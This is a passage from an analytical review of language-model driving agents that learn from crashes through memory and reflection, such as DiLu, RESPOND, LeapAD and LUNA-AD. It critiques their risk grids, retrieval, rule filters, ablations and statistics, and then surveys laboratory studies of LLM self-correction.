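For the side lanes, Chen and colleagues calculate the levels from risk fields, which are areas of road representing the danger around each vehicle. The risk value is the area where two fields overlap, divided by the area of the following vehicle's field, since the follower creates most of the danger. The follower is the car itself when the other vehicle is ahead, and the other vehicle when it is behind. If the car's own field covers 60 m² and 24 m² of it overlaps with the field of a vehicle ahead, the risk value is 24 ÷ 60 = 0.4.

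| Risk value | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.34 | 0 | Safe |
| 0.34 to below 0.66 | 1 | Attention |
| 0.66 to below 0.99 | 2 | Danger |
| 1 | 3 | Critical |

Two exceptions apply. Cells beyond the edge of the road get level 1. Cells in the car's own lane get level 0 if no vehicle is within 30 m. Otherwise, they get level 1, 2 or 3 depending on the time to collision.

One second later in the invented scene with cars 12, 7 and 31, all speeds are unchanged and car 12 is 25 m ahead. The car is closing on it at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 5 seconds. Car 31 is 3 m ahead in the right lane, and car 7 is 47 m ahead in the left lane. The assumptions are that 5 seconds counts as level 1, that the risk values are 0.80 for car 31 and 0.10 for car 7, and that there is nobody behind.

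| | Left lane | Own lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far ahead | 0 | 1 (car 12) | 0 |
| Near ahead | 0 | 0 | 2 (car 31) |
| Beside the car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near behind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Far behind | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scene becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2 and then nine zeros when read row by row. It no longer includes the cars' names or exact positions. The two rear cells on the left now show that no dangerous vehicle is approaching from behind in that lane, which was unclear from the original scene text.

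If the car moves right and hits another car, RESPOND stores a partial pattern that forbids moving right when the right lane has the same risk. It also stores the mirror image, which forbids moving left when the risk is on the left. RESPOND mirrors complete grids too. Mirroring doubles the number of lessons, and it makes sense for collisions because a car takes up the same space on either side. It is less safe for tactics, since many countries have different rules for overtaking on the left and on the right.

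The grid can miss a danger just outside its boundaries. If the car is travelling at 24 m/s and a stationary vehicle is 31 m ahead in its lane, they will collide in 1.3 seconds, but the vehicle is beyond the 30 m limit, so its cell is 0. The memory would then treat the lane ahead as empty, although a separate check of the front risk value might still detect the danger. Level 1 is also ambiguous, because it can mean either a vehicle that needs attention or the edge of the road.

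### How the system finds the lesson again

Text retrieval usually compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Moving car 31 from 6 m away to 60 m away may barely change the score, because the rest of the description stays the same. Two scenes that call for the same manoeuvre may score lower because the cars have different ID numbers and slightly different speeds.

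Chen and colleagues report that similarity scores for a text memory like DiLu's rarely exceeded 0.09. They attribute this to vehicle numbers that don't match and irrelevant variation in the figures. The result is hard to interpret, because descriptions written from one template share most of their words and would normally have a high cosine similarity. If the scores were distances, where 0 means identical, nearly all the scenes were rated as alike. Either way, the scores would be a poor guide to which scene matters.

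LeapAD shortens the text before embedding it, keeping details such as each object's type, lane and distance. This removes some irrelevant wording, but the details Ma, Wen and colleagues list do not include the car's own speed. In their printed example, retrieval groups four scenes with a red light ahead. The car's speeds are 6.74, 3.82, 0.09 and 0.04 m/s, and the decisions are to stop, decelerate, stop and keep speed, respectively. Keeping speed is reasonable for a car that is almost stationary, but it would be a bad example for one approaching the light at 6.74 m/s.

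LeapVAD does not use text to find similar scenes in memory. Ma, Wei and colleagues trained a network to turn the front camera image and the car's own state, including its speed, into 256 numbers. Training moves the numbers for two scenes closer together if their recorded steering (on a scale from −1 to 1) or braking (from 0 to 1) differed by less than 0.04. When they tested retrieval on real recordings from nuScenes, LeapAD's text method was the worst of the methods tested at finding scenes with similar steering and braking.

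That is the better evidence against text retrieval here, though it doesn't show how embeddings treat numbers. The new network had different inputs and had trained on the same similarity that the test measured. A direct test would change one distance in a scene description, keep everything else the same and measure how far the embedding moves. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Ma, Wei and colleagues report such a test. LeapVAD's measure also has a weakness, because a driver who narrowly misses a cyclist without braking produces the same braking record as one on an empty road.

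RESPOND first looks for a stored grid whose 15 numbers all match the current scene's. This avoids confusing 6 m with 60 m whenever the two distances produce different levels. However, 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, grids are possible, so a new scene may often have no exact match. For example, if car 31's risk value fell from 0.66 to 0.65, its level would change from 2 to 1 and the grids would no longer match.

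Chen and colleagues found that approximate matching, which accepts the nearest grid instead of requiring an exact match, made performance worse. The nearest grid can suggest a dangerous move. Suppose the only danger now is a level 2 in the right lane. The memory holds an empty road, where moving right was safe, and a crowded road with the same level 2 on the right plus a 3 and a 2 elsewhere. The empty road is at distance 2 and the crowded one at √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, so a nearest-grid search would choose the empty road and suggest moving into the occupied lane.

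They use partial patterns instead. A FRONT or REAR pattern covers the car's own lane and can suggest changing lanes, while a LEFT or RIGHT pattern covers a side lane and can forbid a move into it. In the scene above, the RIGHT pattern still applies if car 12 disappears, because it depends only on the right column. A partial pattern is closer to a usable lesson than a complete scene, since it separates the danger from the surrounding traffic.

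Hybrid-Driving illustrates that numbers alone don't guarantee good matching between scenes. It divides the surroundings into left, rear, front and right areas and gives each a level. The level is −1 for an empty area, 0 for a time to collision of 4 seconds or more, and 1 to 4 for shorter times, with 4 for less than one second. To compare two scenes, Wang and colleagues convert the levels −1 to 4 into 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, normalize them and measure the difference.

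If normalizing means dividing by the sum, as this type of comparison requires, an empty road gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which becomes four values of 0.25. Imminent danger on every side gives 11, 11, 11, 11, which also becomes four values of 0.25. The method would rate the two scenes as identical because it compares only how danger is distributed around the car, not how much there is.

### What can overrule the model

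Hybrid-Driving uses written rules to remove infeasible or prohibited actions before the language model answers. The model then chooses from the remaining actions, with the estimated risk of each in its prompt. A rule can prevent the first crash of its kind, whereas reflection can help only after one has happened. But the rules cover only anticipated situations, and the risk estimates are less reliable than they appear.

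The overall risk of a scene is 0.2 × left + 0.3 × rear + 0.3 × front + 0.2 × right. If a collision with the car in front is less than a second away and the other areas are empty, the score is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 = 0.5. Four vehicles in different areas, each between three and four seconds from a collision, score 1.0, so the weighted average rates the far more urgent scene as half as risky. Because the score is based on time to collision, it can also miss a car alongside, as in the crash with vehicle 408.

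RESPOND sets overall risk to the larger of the front and rear risk values instead of an average, with a threshold of 0.75.

At 0.75 or above, RESPOND first looks for an exact match marked with full confidence. If it finds one, it carries out the stored action without calling the language model. If only a partial pattern matches, that pattern may supply a strategy such as changing lanes, rules remove unsafe actions, and GPT-4o-mini chooses from the rest. If nothing matches, the model receives the risk values and has to choose a cautious action without examples.

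Below 0.75, an exact match can still make the car keep its speed without a call to the model. A user's stored driving preferences can also guide the choice when enabled. In other cases, the software removes a lane change if the risk on that side is too high, and the model picks from the remaining actions.

If the front risk value in the worked scene is 0.5, the scene falls below the threshold. The software removes "change lane right" because of car 31, leaving accelerate, keep speed, decelerate and change lane left. Accelerating towards car 12 is still allowed because the rules for this range restrict only lane changes. If car 12 then brakes and the front value rises to 0.80, the scene moves above the threshold. A FRONT pattern can then suggest changing lanes, while the RIGHT pattern still blocks a change to the right.

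The 0.75 threshold doesn't account for the side lanes, so a car directly beside the vehicle can't put the scene in the high-risk range, however dangerous a lane change would be. The rule that removes lane changes has to cover that case. Chen and colleagues report that without the rules, the language model attempted unsafe lane changes in 20 to 30 per cent of high-risk cases.

The shortcut for exact matches gives reflection much more influence than in DiLu. When GPT-4o proposes a corrected action after a crash, RESPOND immediately stores it with full confidence. Chen and colleagues call the reused actions validated, but they describe no rerun to check the correction first. A bad correction can therefore become an automatic response in a dangerous scene, whereas in DiLu it becomes one of several examples that the driving model may ignore.

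LUNA-AD puts its check after the language model. Its motion planner keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.1, works out a path for each and scores the paths for safety, comfort and traffic rules. If two paths follow their intended actions equally well, the planner in effect compares

probability × (path quality)^0.3.

In the example with ten judgements, cruising has a probability of 0.62 and decelerating 0.35, while accelerating is excluded because its probability of 0.04 is below 0.1. If the cruising path has a quality of 0.5 and the decelerating path 0.9, cruising scores 0.50 and decelerating 0.34, so the planner chooses cruising. If the quality of the cruising path falls to 0.1, its score falls to 0.31 and the planner chooses decelerating. The planner can therefore reject the model's preferred action, but only when the path for that action is much worse than the alternative.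 It can't recover an action that the model rated below 0.1, even if that was the only safe one.

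## Simulator trials with memory or reflection removed

Any of these parts could be responsible for a system's good results. The most direct test is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part and leaves the rest unchanged. If a system drives just as well without reflection, reflection wasn't responsible for its good results.

Most of these memories hold ordinary examples of good driving as well as corrections produced by reflection, so removing the whole memory does not isolate the effect of reflection. Only removing the corrections while keeping the other examples can test whether a system learns from its crashes, and researchers have done this less often than removing the whole memory.

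### DiLu with more and fewer examples

Wen and colleagues tested DiLu on a four-lane motorway with a traffic density of 2.0, a setting that later papers adopted as standard. A complete drive has 30 decision steps, and the score is the number of steps completed without a collision. They varied the number of cases in memory (5, 20 or 40) and the number copied into each prompt (none, one, three or five). They ran each combination ten times, using a different seed to generate the traffic each time.

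Without examples, DiLu completed no drives, and its median drive lasted fewer than 5 steps. With 40 cases in memory, the median was 25 steps with one example per prompt, 27 with three and the full 30 with five. This effect is large enough to detect in only ten drives. GPT-3.5 clearly needed examples to drive in this simulator with this prompt.

It is less clear how the examples helped the model. They contain a routine for checking each action and a preferred following distance, both of which could help in almost any scene. Testing the model with random cases from memory in its prompt would show how much the benefit depends on finding similar ones, but Wen and colleagues report no such test.

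The DiLu paper compares the two kinds of case that its system collects. Starting from a memory of 20 cases, it adds 12 decisions from safe drives, 6 corrections from crashes, or all 18. The table gives the number of steps completed. About a quarter of drives fall below the lower quartile and about a quarter above the upper one.

| Memory | Cases | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
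|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting memory | 20 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 22 | 30 |
| With safe decisions | 32 | 3 | 7 | 24.5 | 29.3 | 30 |
| With corrections | 26 | 4 | 7.75 | 21.5 | 30 | 30 |
| With both | 38 | 5 | 7.8 | 24.5 | 30 | 30 |

Adding the corrections to a memory that already held the 12 safe decisions left the median at 24.5 steps. The worst drive improved from 3 steps to 5, and the lower quartile rose by less than one step. Wen and colleagues write that the version with both safe decisions and corrections did better on every measure, but on the median, the upper quartile and the highest result it only tied with a version that had one or the other.

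The corrections raised the median more per case than the safe decisions did. Six corrections raised it by 11.5 steps, while twelve safe decisions raised it by 14.5. The corrections may also have led to more complete drives. If each row covers ten drives and the quartiles follow the usual interpolation, three drives finished with the safe decisions and four or five with the corrections. Regardless of these assumptions, none of the four versions finished more than half of its drives, since its median would then have been 30.

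Differences this large can arise even when the number of cases in memory stays the same. In another experiment in the same paper, a 20-case memory gave a median of 13 steps with three examples per prompt and 30 with five, in the same traffic. The starting memory in the table also had 20 cases, and its median was 10. Wen and colleagues don't say how many examples per prompt they used for the table. If they used three, two memories of the same size differed by three steps, the same as the gap between the corrections and the safe decisions.

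GPT-4 wrote the corrections, whereas GPT-3.5 wrote the safe decisions, and the corrections come from scenes in which the car was about to crash. The corrections may have helped because a better model wrote them, or because they covered dangerous situations missing from the memory, and either could be true even if GPT-4 learned nothing from the crash.

The missing control would give GPT-4 the same six scenes without mentioning a collision or a mistake, and store its answers in memory. If that memory worked as well as the one with corrections, the benefit would come from a stronger teacher rather than from reflection. Adding six safe decisions instead of twelve would also help, because both memories would then grow by the same amount.

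### Seven successes in ten drives

With 40 cases in memory, DiLu completed 70 per cent of its drives in the standard setting. Wen and colleagues describe ten test scenes per setting, which would mean seven successes. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. One common method finds the lower limit p by solving

sum over k from 7 to 10 of C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k) = 0.025,

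where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k drives out of ten. At this success rate, seven or more successes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which seven or fewer would be equally rare. The result runs from 35 to 93 per cent, so DiLu might crash in most of its drives or in fewer than one in ten.

The number of drives is uncertain because DiLu's reported success rates in denser traffic include 65 and 35 per cent, which are impossible with ten drives. If there were 20 drives per setting, 14 successes would give an interval from 46 to 88 per cent. Such intervals don't account for the choice of test scenes, and *PADriver* (2025), a paper on another language-model driver, notes that DiLu's ten seeds came from a set its developers had fixed by hand.

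Wen and colleagues compared this result with GRAD, a driving system trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. GRAD succeeded in 69 per cent of its drives. With so few tests, the one-point difference is not meaningful. The main claim is that DiLu was more efficient, matching GRAD with 40 stored cases while GRAD needed 600,000 training episodes.

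The comparison between DiLu's 40 cases and GRAD's training relies on an inconsistent figure. The main text gives 600,000 episodes for GRAD, but the appendix gives 600,000 action steps. If the appendix is right and GRAD's training drives lasted up to 30 steps, like the test drives, GRAD trained on at least 20,000 drives, and the main text overstates its training by up to a factor of 30. The comparison also leaves out the text OpenAI used to train its models and the drives DiLu made to collect its cases.

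GRAD also had a somewhat different goal. For each step it survived, it earned 0.2 points, plus 0 to 0.8 more as its speed rose from 10 to 32 m/s. Thirty safe steps at 10 m/s would earn 6 points (30 × 0.2), while seven steps at 32 m/s followed by a crash would earn 7 (7 × 1). The appendix lists no separate penalty for collisions, so GRAD may have learned to accept crashes in return for speed, which would have lowered its success rate. A version trained mainly to avoid collisions would make a fairer comparison.

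### LUNA-AD without its corrections

LUNA-AD provides a cleaner test of reflection on many more scenes. Yao and colleagues first ran it on 318 nuPlan scenarios, where DeepSeek-R1 reviewed its failures and added corrections to the memory. They then tested it on two sets of other scenarios, one chosen for difficulty and one at random, and ran each set once with replayed traffic and once with cars that react. A drive counts as a success unless nuPlan reduces its score to zero.

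The comparison version has the same small model, planner and stored demonstrations, but no reflection. Yao and colleagues report success rates as percentages. Each rate must be a whole number of successful drives divided by the number of scenarios, so one can work out the number of scenarios from the percentages. The rates fit 272 scenarios for the difficult set and 261 for the random set.

| Scenarios and traffic | Without reflection | Full system | Gain |
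|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, replayed | 243 of 272 (89.34%) | 244 of 272 (89.71%) | 1 |
| Difficult, reactive | 244 of 272 (89.71%) | 246 of 272 (90.44%) | 2 |
| Random, replayed | 253 of 261 (96.93%) | 253 of 261 (96.93%) | 0 |
| Random, reactive | 251 of 261 (96.17%) | 252 of 261 (96.55%) | 1 |

Reflection therefore gained four successes in 1,066 test drives. These are net figures, so a gain of one could mean that the system fixed five scenarios but newly failed four others. Even the largest gain could easily be luck. If reflection had no effect, any changed result would be equally likely to be better or worse, so two changes would both be improvements one time in four. The average nuPlan score rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points out of 100 in three of the tests and fell by 0.15 in the fourth.

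This is weak evidence that reflection helped, but it doesn't show that the corrections were bad. There were probably few of them. If LUNA-AD failed about as often in the 318 practice scenarios as in the tests, between 10 and 34 drives would have failed. Even with some extra corrections for stalls, the total would be small compared with the 10,200 demonstrations already in memory, and each prompt includes only three cases. Yao and colleagues don't report how many corrections there were or how often the software retrieved them, so readers can't tell whether the corrections were useless or unused.

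Removing retrieval altogether hurt performance more. In the random scenarios with reactive traffic, LUNA-AD's successes fell from 252 to 241 and its nuPlan score from 87.02 to 82.39. The small model had trained on prompts with zero to three examples, so it had already seen prompts without any. The retrieved cases evidently help in reactive traffic, but nearly all of them came from DeepSeek's original demonstrations rather than from failures.

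The quality of those demonstrations also mattered more than the corrections did. When Yao and colleagues trained the small model on single answers from the larger one, it succeeded in 233 of the difficult scenarios in each traffic mode. Training it on summaries of ten sampled answers, weighted by confidence, raised this to 243 in one mode and 244 in the other. Reflection then added one or two more successes.

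### Driving the same route again

In some trials, the system returns to the place where it failed. This is closer to how Reflexion works, and a useful correction should have a visible effect. But these trials should be compared with drives that repeat the route without correction.

LeapAD's reflection experiment lacks this comparison. Ma and colleagues started with a memory of 900 cases and selected routes on which LeapAD had scored below 50 out of 100. GPT-4 reviewed the crashes, the software stored the corrections, and LeapAD drove the routes again, over several rounds. The average score rose, although scores on some routes temporarily fell. Ma and colleagues attributed these declines to randomness in the simulator and the limits of the vision model.

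The same randomness could also explain some of the improvement. Suppose a route scores 30 half of the time and 90 the other half, depending on traffic, and enters the experiment only if it scores 30. Its expected score on the next attempt is 60, so it appears to improve by 30 points even though the system has learned nothing. This is called regression to the mean. Driving the selected routes several more times with an unchanged memory would show how large this effect was.

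LeapAD's other ablations suggest how much to expect from extra cases alone. Its score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction. With a memory of 9,000 cases, the average was 51.77 with no examples in the prompt, 64.95 with one, 71.20 with two and 72.33 with three. With three examples, the score depended on the size of the memory:

| Cases in memory | Score |
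|---|---|
| 90 | 60.72 |
| 900 | 66.68 |
| 9,000 | 72.33 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of stored cases added about six points to the score. On that trend, adding 100 ordinary cases to 900 would raise the score by about 0.3 points. If adding 100 corrections raised it by several points more than repeating the test with an unchanged memory did, the extra gain would have to come from the content of the corrections or from how well they matched the routes.

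The complete LeapAD scored 83.11, compared with 75.73 for a version with no experience of the test town. This difference can't be attributed to reflection alone, because the complete system had about 9,000 additional ordinary cases from that town as well as about 100 corrections. The ablations above used an uncleaned memory from the test town. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues removed some low-quality cases that came from low-scoring routes. LeapAD then scored 69.90 without examples and 78.07 with three, compared with 51.77 and 72.33 in the ablations. They didn't test the cleaning by itself, and the two experiments may have differed in other ways, so these figures are only weak evidence that discarding bad examples could matter as much as writing new ones.

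*LimSim++* (Fu, Lei and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar memory on a single city route. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination within 80 seconds without a collision or driving in the wrong lane. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 50 per cent of drives without memory and in 100 per cent with a memory of ten cases, three of which went into each prompt. Fu and colleagues ran ten drives per scenario in their tests of other roads. If they did the same here, successes rose from five to ten, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

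In one of the printed examples, the stored case is clearly linked to the improvement. Without memory, GPT-3.5 stopped well before a junction without traffic lights and waited until time ran out. With a similar case in its prompt, it correctly decided that it didn't have to stop and drove on. In another example, GPT-3.5 made a dangerous lane change and crashed without memory, but with memory it stayed behind the other car until it was safe to move over.

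The experiment shows that GPT-3.5 can use a sound correction on the route where the mistake occurred. It does not show that a language model can produce one, because human experts wrote these corrections. The result is best read as an estimate of what reflection could achieve if its corrections were reliable. Switching to a better model, GPT-4, had a similar effect on this route, with 90 per cent of drives succeeding without memory.

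### Whether the same kind of crash recurs

Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether reflection corrects mistakes. They forced particular types of collision, such as one caused by an aggressive cut-in, and let the system reflect once. They then put it in scenes with the same basic arrangement of vehicles but different lane counts or traffic densities, and counted how many repeat crashes it avoided.

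| System | Danger in front or behind | Danger at the side |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | About 30% | About 30% |
| RESPOND with exact matches only | 57% | 57% |
| RESPOND with exact matches and partial patterns | 100% | 97% |

This test follows one mistake from the crash to a later scene where the lesson should apply, whereas an overall success rate also counts crashes unrelated to that lesson. The system has to store a useful correction, recognize a scene that is similar but not identical, and act differently there. A failure at any of these steps should appear in the result.

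The gap of about 40 percentage points between the two versions of RESPOND suggests that the form of the lesson matters. Both versions reflect on crashes, so the gain comes from the partial patterns, which fit more scenes than exact matches do.

The test does not measure how often the crash would recur without reflection. Suppose that 100 forced crashes are followed by 100 similar scenes, and that slightly different traffic or a different answer from the model prevents 30 of the repeats. A system that learned nothing would then appear to have eliminated 30 per cent of its crashes. This effect could account for all of DiLu's result. It is much less likely to explain RESPOND's results of 97 and 100 per cent, but Chen and colleagues do not report the number of scenes, which is needed to judge how precise those figures are.

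Reflection on a lane-change crash uses a fixed rule, rather than a language model, to store the lesson, so the 97 per cent for side-lane danger mainly measures whether the software recognizes the pattern again. The 100 per cent for danger in front or behind is better evidence that a language model can correct a mistake, because GPT-4o reviews those crashes.

The test also did not include scenes that look similar but where the forbidden move is safe. A system could therefore avoid repeating a lane-change crash by never changing lanes again. To rule this out, researchers would have to count the safe and useful manoeuvres that each new lesson prevents.

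The comparison with DiLu also overstates how many collisions DiLu needed. Chen and colleagues write that DiLu needed about 40 to reach a 70 per cent success rate, while RESPOND needed six, but 40 is the number of cases in DiLu's memory. People wrote five of those cases, and many of the others came from safe drives. In DiLu's ablation, the added cases included two safe decisions for every correction. If the other 35 cases had the same mix, about 12 came from crashes, and RESPOND would have needed about half as many crashes as DiLu instead of about a seventh.

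RESPOND's own collision count is also unclear. Chen and colleagues define it in a note as the number of collisions needed to reach 70 per cent success, but RESPOND already achieves 70 per cent with an empty memory. Elsewhere, they say RESPOND reached 100 per cent after six collisions, which fits their other results better.

Chen and colleagues don't describe rerunning DiLu, and the success rates they list for it are the same as those Wen and colleagues reported. Their recurrence figure for DiLu must have another source, because DiLu's paper contains no such test. They did compare their grid with a text memory resembling DiLu's, so they may have measured recurrence with that instead. The result would depend heavily on the models and stored cases they used, and they give no details of either.

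### How much the rules contribute

Among the success rates, RESPOND's memory ablation is the strongest evidence that learning from crashes helps. In the standard setting, RESPOND completed 70 per cent of drives with no memory, 85 per cent with exact matches, and 100 per cent with both exact matches and partial patterns. The memory started empty, and Chen and colleagues credit the 100 per cent result to 16 entries from six crashes, so removing the memory removes little besides the lessons of those crashes.

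All of RESPOND's success rates in simulation are multiples of 5 per cent, which would fit 20 drives per setting. In that case, the successes rose from 14 to 17 and then to 20. The overall rise would have about a 2 per cent probability of happening by chance, but the step from 17 to 20 could easily be luck. Even 20 successes in 20 drives would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 83 per cent.

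But RESPOND with no memory already performs as well as DiLu with 40 cases, probably partly because it uses a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, and partly because its prompt includes calculated danger values. With no memory, removing those values lowered its success rate by 20 percentage points, from 70 to 50 per cent. Learning from crashes added 30 points, some of which came from the fixed rule for lane-change crashes. Chen and colleagues don't say how many of the six crashes the rule handled and how many went to GPT-4o.

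Hybrid-Driving, which has no reflection, shows more clearly what the rules contribute. Wang and colleagues ran each version for 40 drives in the same standard setting, with GPT-3.5 making the decisions.

| Version | Successful drives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 3 | 7.5% |
| With estimated risks of each action | 7 | 17.5% |
| With rules that remove bad actions | 20 | 50% |
| With both | 32 | 80% |

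The rules alone produced 17 more successes. The risk estimates added only four by themselves but 12 when the rules were present. Wang and colleagues explain that the rules prevent common collisions and the estimates help in situations the rules don't cover. The results show that GPT-3.5 can reach a success rate similar to DiLu's without ever reviewing a crash. The confidence interval for 32 successes in 40 drives is 64 to 91 per cent, so the results don't establish that Hybrid-Driving is safer than DiLu.

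Much of LUNA-AD's performance comes from its motion planner, which finds paths with a method called Diffusion-ES. When Yao and colleagues tested Diffusion-ES as a planner on its own, it succeeded in 231 of the 272 difficult scenarios with replayed traffic and 237 with reactive traffic, compared with 244 and 246 for LUNA-AD. PDM-Closed, a planner based entirely on rules, matched LUNA-AD in the random scenarios with reactive traffic, where each succeeded in 252 of 261. In the difficult scenarios with reactive traffic, PDM-Closed succeeded in 233, fewer than LUNA-AD's 246.

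The effect of rules is hardest to isolate in LeapAD, where GPT-4's driving instructions include written traffic rules. Ma and colleagues found that these rules made GPT-4's driving safer but give no figures. The prompt for reviewing crashes builds on the same instructions, so some corrections may only restate a rule that the small model had failed to follow, such as stopping at a red light. An obvious comparison would be to put the rules directly into the small model's prompt.

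### Repeated figures and repeated experiments

DiLu's 70 per cent and GRAD's 69 per cent also appear in the papers on Hybrid-Driving and RESPOND. Neither paper describes running either system again, so these are almost certainly the original measurements and not independent confirmation.

Chen and colleagues report a different result for DiLu, a success rate of 93 per cent in the *PADriver* setting, which uses 30 consecutive seeds and ten decisions per second instead of one. That would be 28 successes in 30 drives, with a confidence interval from 78 to 99 per cent. The seeds are a better sample than those in DiLu's own tests. But the car averaged only 12.85 m/s, which can make collisions rarer, and there is no matching result for DiLu without its memory.

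Wang and Tan (2025), in *Research on Decision-making of Autonomous Driving in Highway Environment*, report on another system that accumulates driving experience. In simulated motorway traffic, its success rate was 7 per cent higher than a rule-based method's and 4 per cent higher than a data-driven method's. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't show how much, if any, of the difference came from the accumulated experience.

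Other studies only partly confirm DiLu's finding that GPT-3.5 can't drive without examples. In Hybrid-Driving's tests, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 drives without rules or risk estimates. In *LimSim++*, however, it completed half of its city-route drives without memory, and GPT-4o-mini did equally well on the motorway without memory or danger values. A weak model that receives only a list of positions and speeds has the most to gain from stored examples, so DiLu's large improvement may not carry over to better models or more helpful prompts.

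Jia and Li's rebuilt DiLu is the closest to an independent repeat of the memory ablation, and only one of its ten memories did better than no memory. Wen and colleagues report results for one set of 12 safe decisions and one set of 6 corrections. Cases from a few more drives might have reversed which set had the better results.

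## Laboratory tests of self-correction and memory reuse

A driving trial tests all the steps of reflection at once, from detecting a failure to applying the lesson later. Laboratory experiments, nearly all outside driving, can test these steps separately. Many also use hundreds of questions with known answers, so luck affects their results less than it would in a trial of ten or twenty drives.

### Revision without new information

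Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known negative result in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, up to twice. In one version, software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process once they matched. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

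| Model and questions | First answer | After revision, software stops at a correct answer | After two rounds, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The stopping rule, rather than self-correction, may account for most of the gains in the third column. Suppose a program kept GPT-3.5's correct answers to the common-sense questions, which have five options each, and replaced each wrong answer with a random choice among the options not yet tried. The first round would correct a quarter of the 24.2 per cent that were wrong, adding about 6 points, and the second round would add another 6, for a total of 87.9 per cent. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 per cent by reviewing its own answers. For GPT-4, the same guessing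 would give 91 per cent, more than the 85.5 it achieved by reviewing its answers.

Without the stopping rule, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics questions. When it changed an answer, it more often made a correct answer wrong than a wrong answer correct. Huang and colleagues point out that Reflexion's reported gains in question answering also depended on access to the correct answers.

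Huang and colleagues also found that revision can look more effective than it is when the review prompt contains information the first prompt lacked. In an earlier study of a constrained writing task, revision raised the score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues wrote a fuller first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no convincing evidence that prompting alone enables a model to correct itself in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check separately. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or after large-scale training in revision.

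Kamoi and colleagues also set conditions for a fair test. The first answer should draw on all the information available to the reviewer, and the same model should write and review it. DiLu, LeapAD and LUNA-AD don't meet the second condition, because in each a larger or stronger model reviews the driving model's decisions. Their results may show that a strong model can teach a weaker one, but they aren't evidence of self-correction.

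### Finding a mistake and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding a mistake separately from correcting it. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning by PaLM 2, a Google model, on simple tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects that people swap. For most tasks, human annotators marked the first mistake in each chain, and they almost always agreed. GPT-4, the best language model tested, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none in 53 per cent of cases. GPT-3.5 was correct in at most 15 per cent. DiLu uses GPT-4 as its reviewer and GPT-3.5 as its driver.

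To test whether PaLM 2 could correct a mistake once it was located, Tyen and colleagues gave it the location. PaLM 2 discarded that step, generated a different one and continued from there. Across the five tasks, this corrected between 18 and 44 per cent of wrong answers. Restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected only 5 to 22 per cent. Even with the right location, the procedure made up to 11 per cent of correct answers wrong.

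PaLM 2 tried again from the right place without having to explain what had gone wrong. This suggests that much of the value of reflection could come from finding the faulty decision, and less from the written analysis. In a simulation, restarting began to do more good than harm on most tasks once about 60 to 70 per cent of the identified locations were right.

In driving, LeapAD's reviewer has to find the faulty decision among ten. DiLu skips this search by giving GPT-4 one decision as the cause. If that decision was not the cause, GPT-4 is trying to correct the wrong one, much like PaLM 2 restarting from a random step.

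### People and models revise the same answers

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), five models and a group of non-expert crowdworkers answered the same questions, then saw their answers again and could revise them. One task was to guess a film reviewer's rating, from 1 to 10, from the text of the review. In another, they saw a mathematics question with an answer that might be wrong, and chose which of four explanations led to that answer. The third task was about the timing and order of events.

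| | Film ratings, squared error (lower is better) | Mathematics, % correct | Order of events, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude-3.5 | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
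| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |

People improved on all three tasks, while every model got worse at film ratings and changed little on the other two. Tao and colleagues then ran each test ten times, comparing revision with answering the question afresh. On the mathematics task, revision made no reliable difference for four models and made Claude-3.5 slightly worse. They conclude that apparent reflection is mostly the model generating another answer.

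They also write that revision never produced a statistically significant improvement, but their own results include one. Claude-3.5's score on the order of events rose from 53.0 to 54.8 per cent (p ≈ 0.002). The gain is small, so their conclusion still mostly holds. Some of the damage to the film ratings also came from the prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. A neutral prompt that asked for a change only if the model found a specific error reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

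An inability to detect mistakes doesn't fully explain the failure, because on the mathematics task the models revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones. On the film ratings, which have no clear standard of correctness, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

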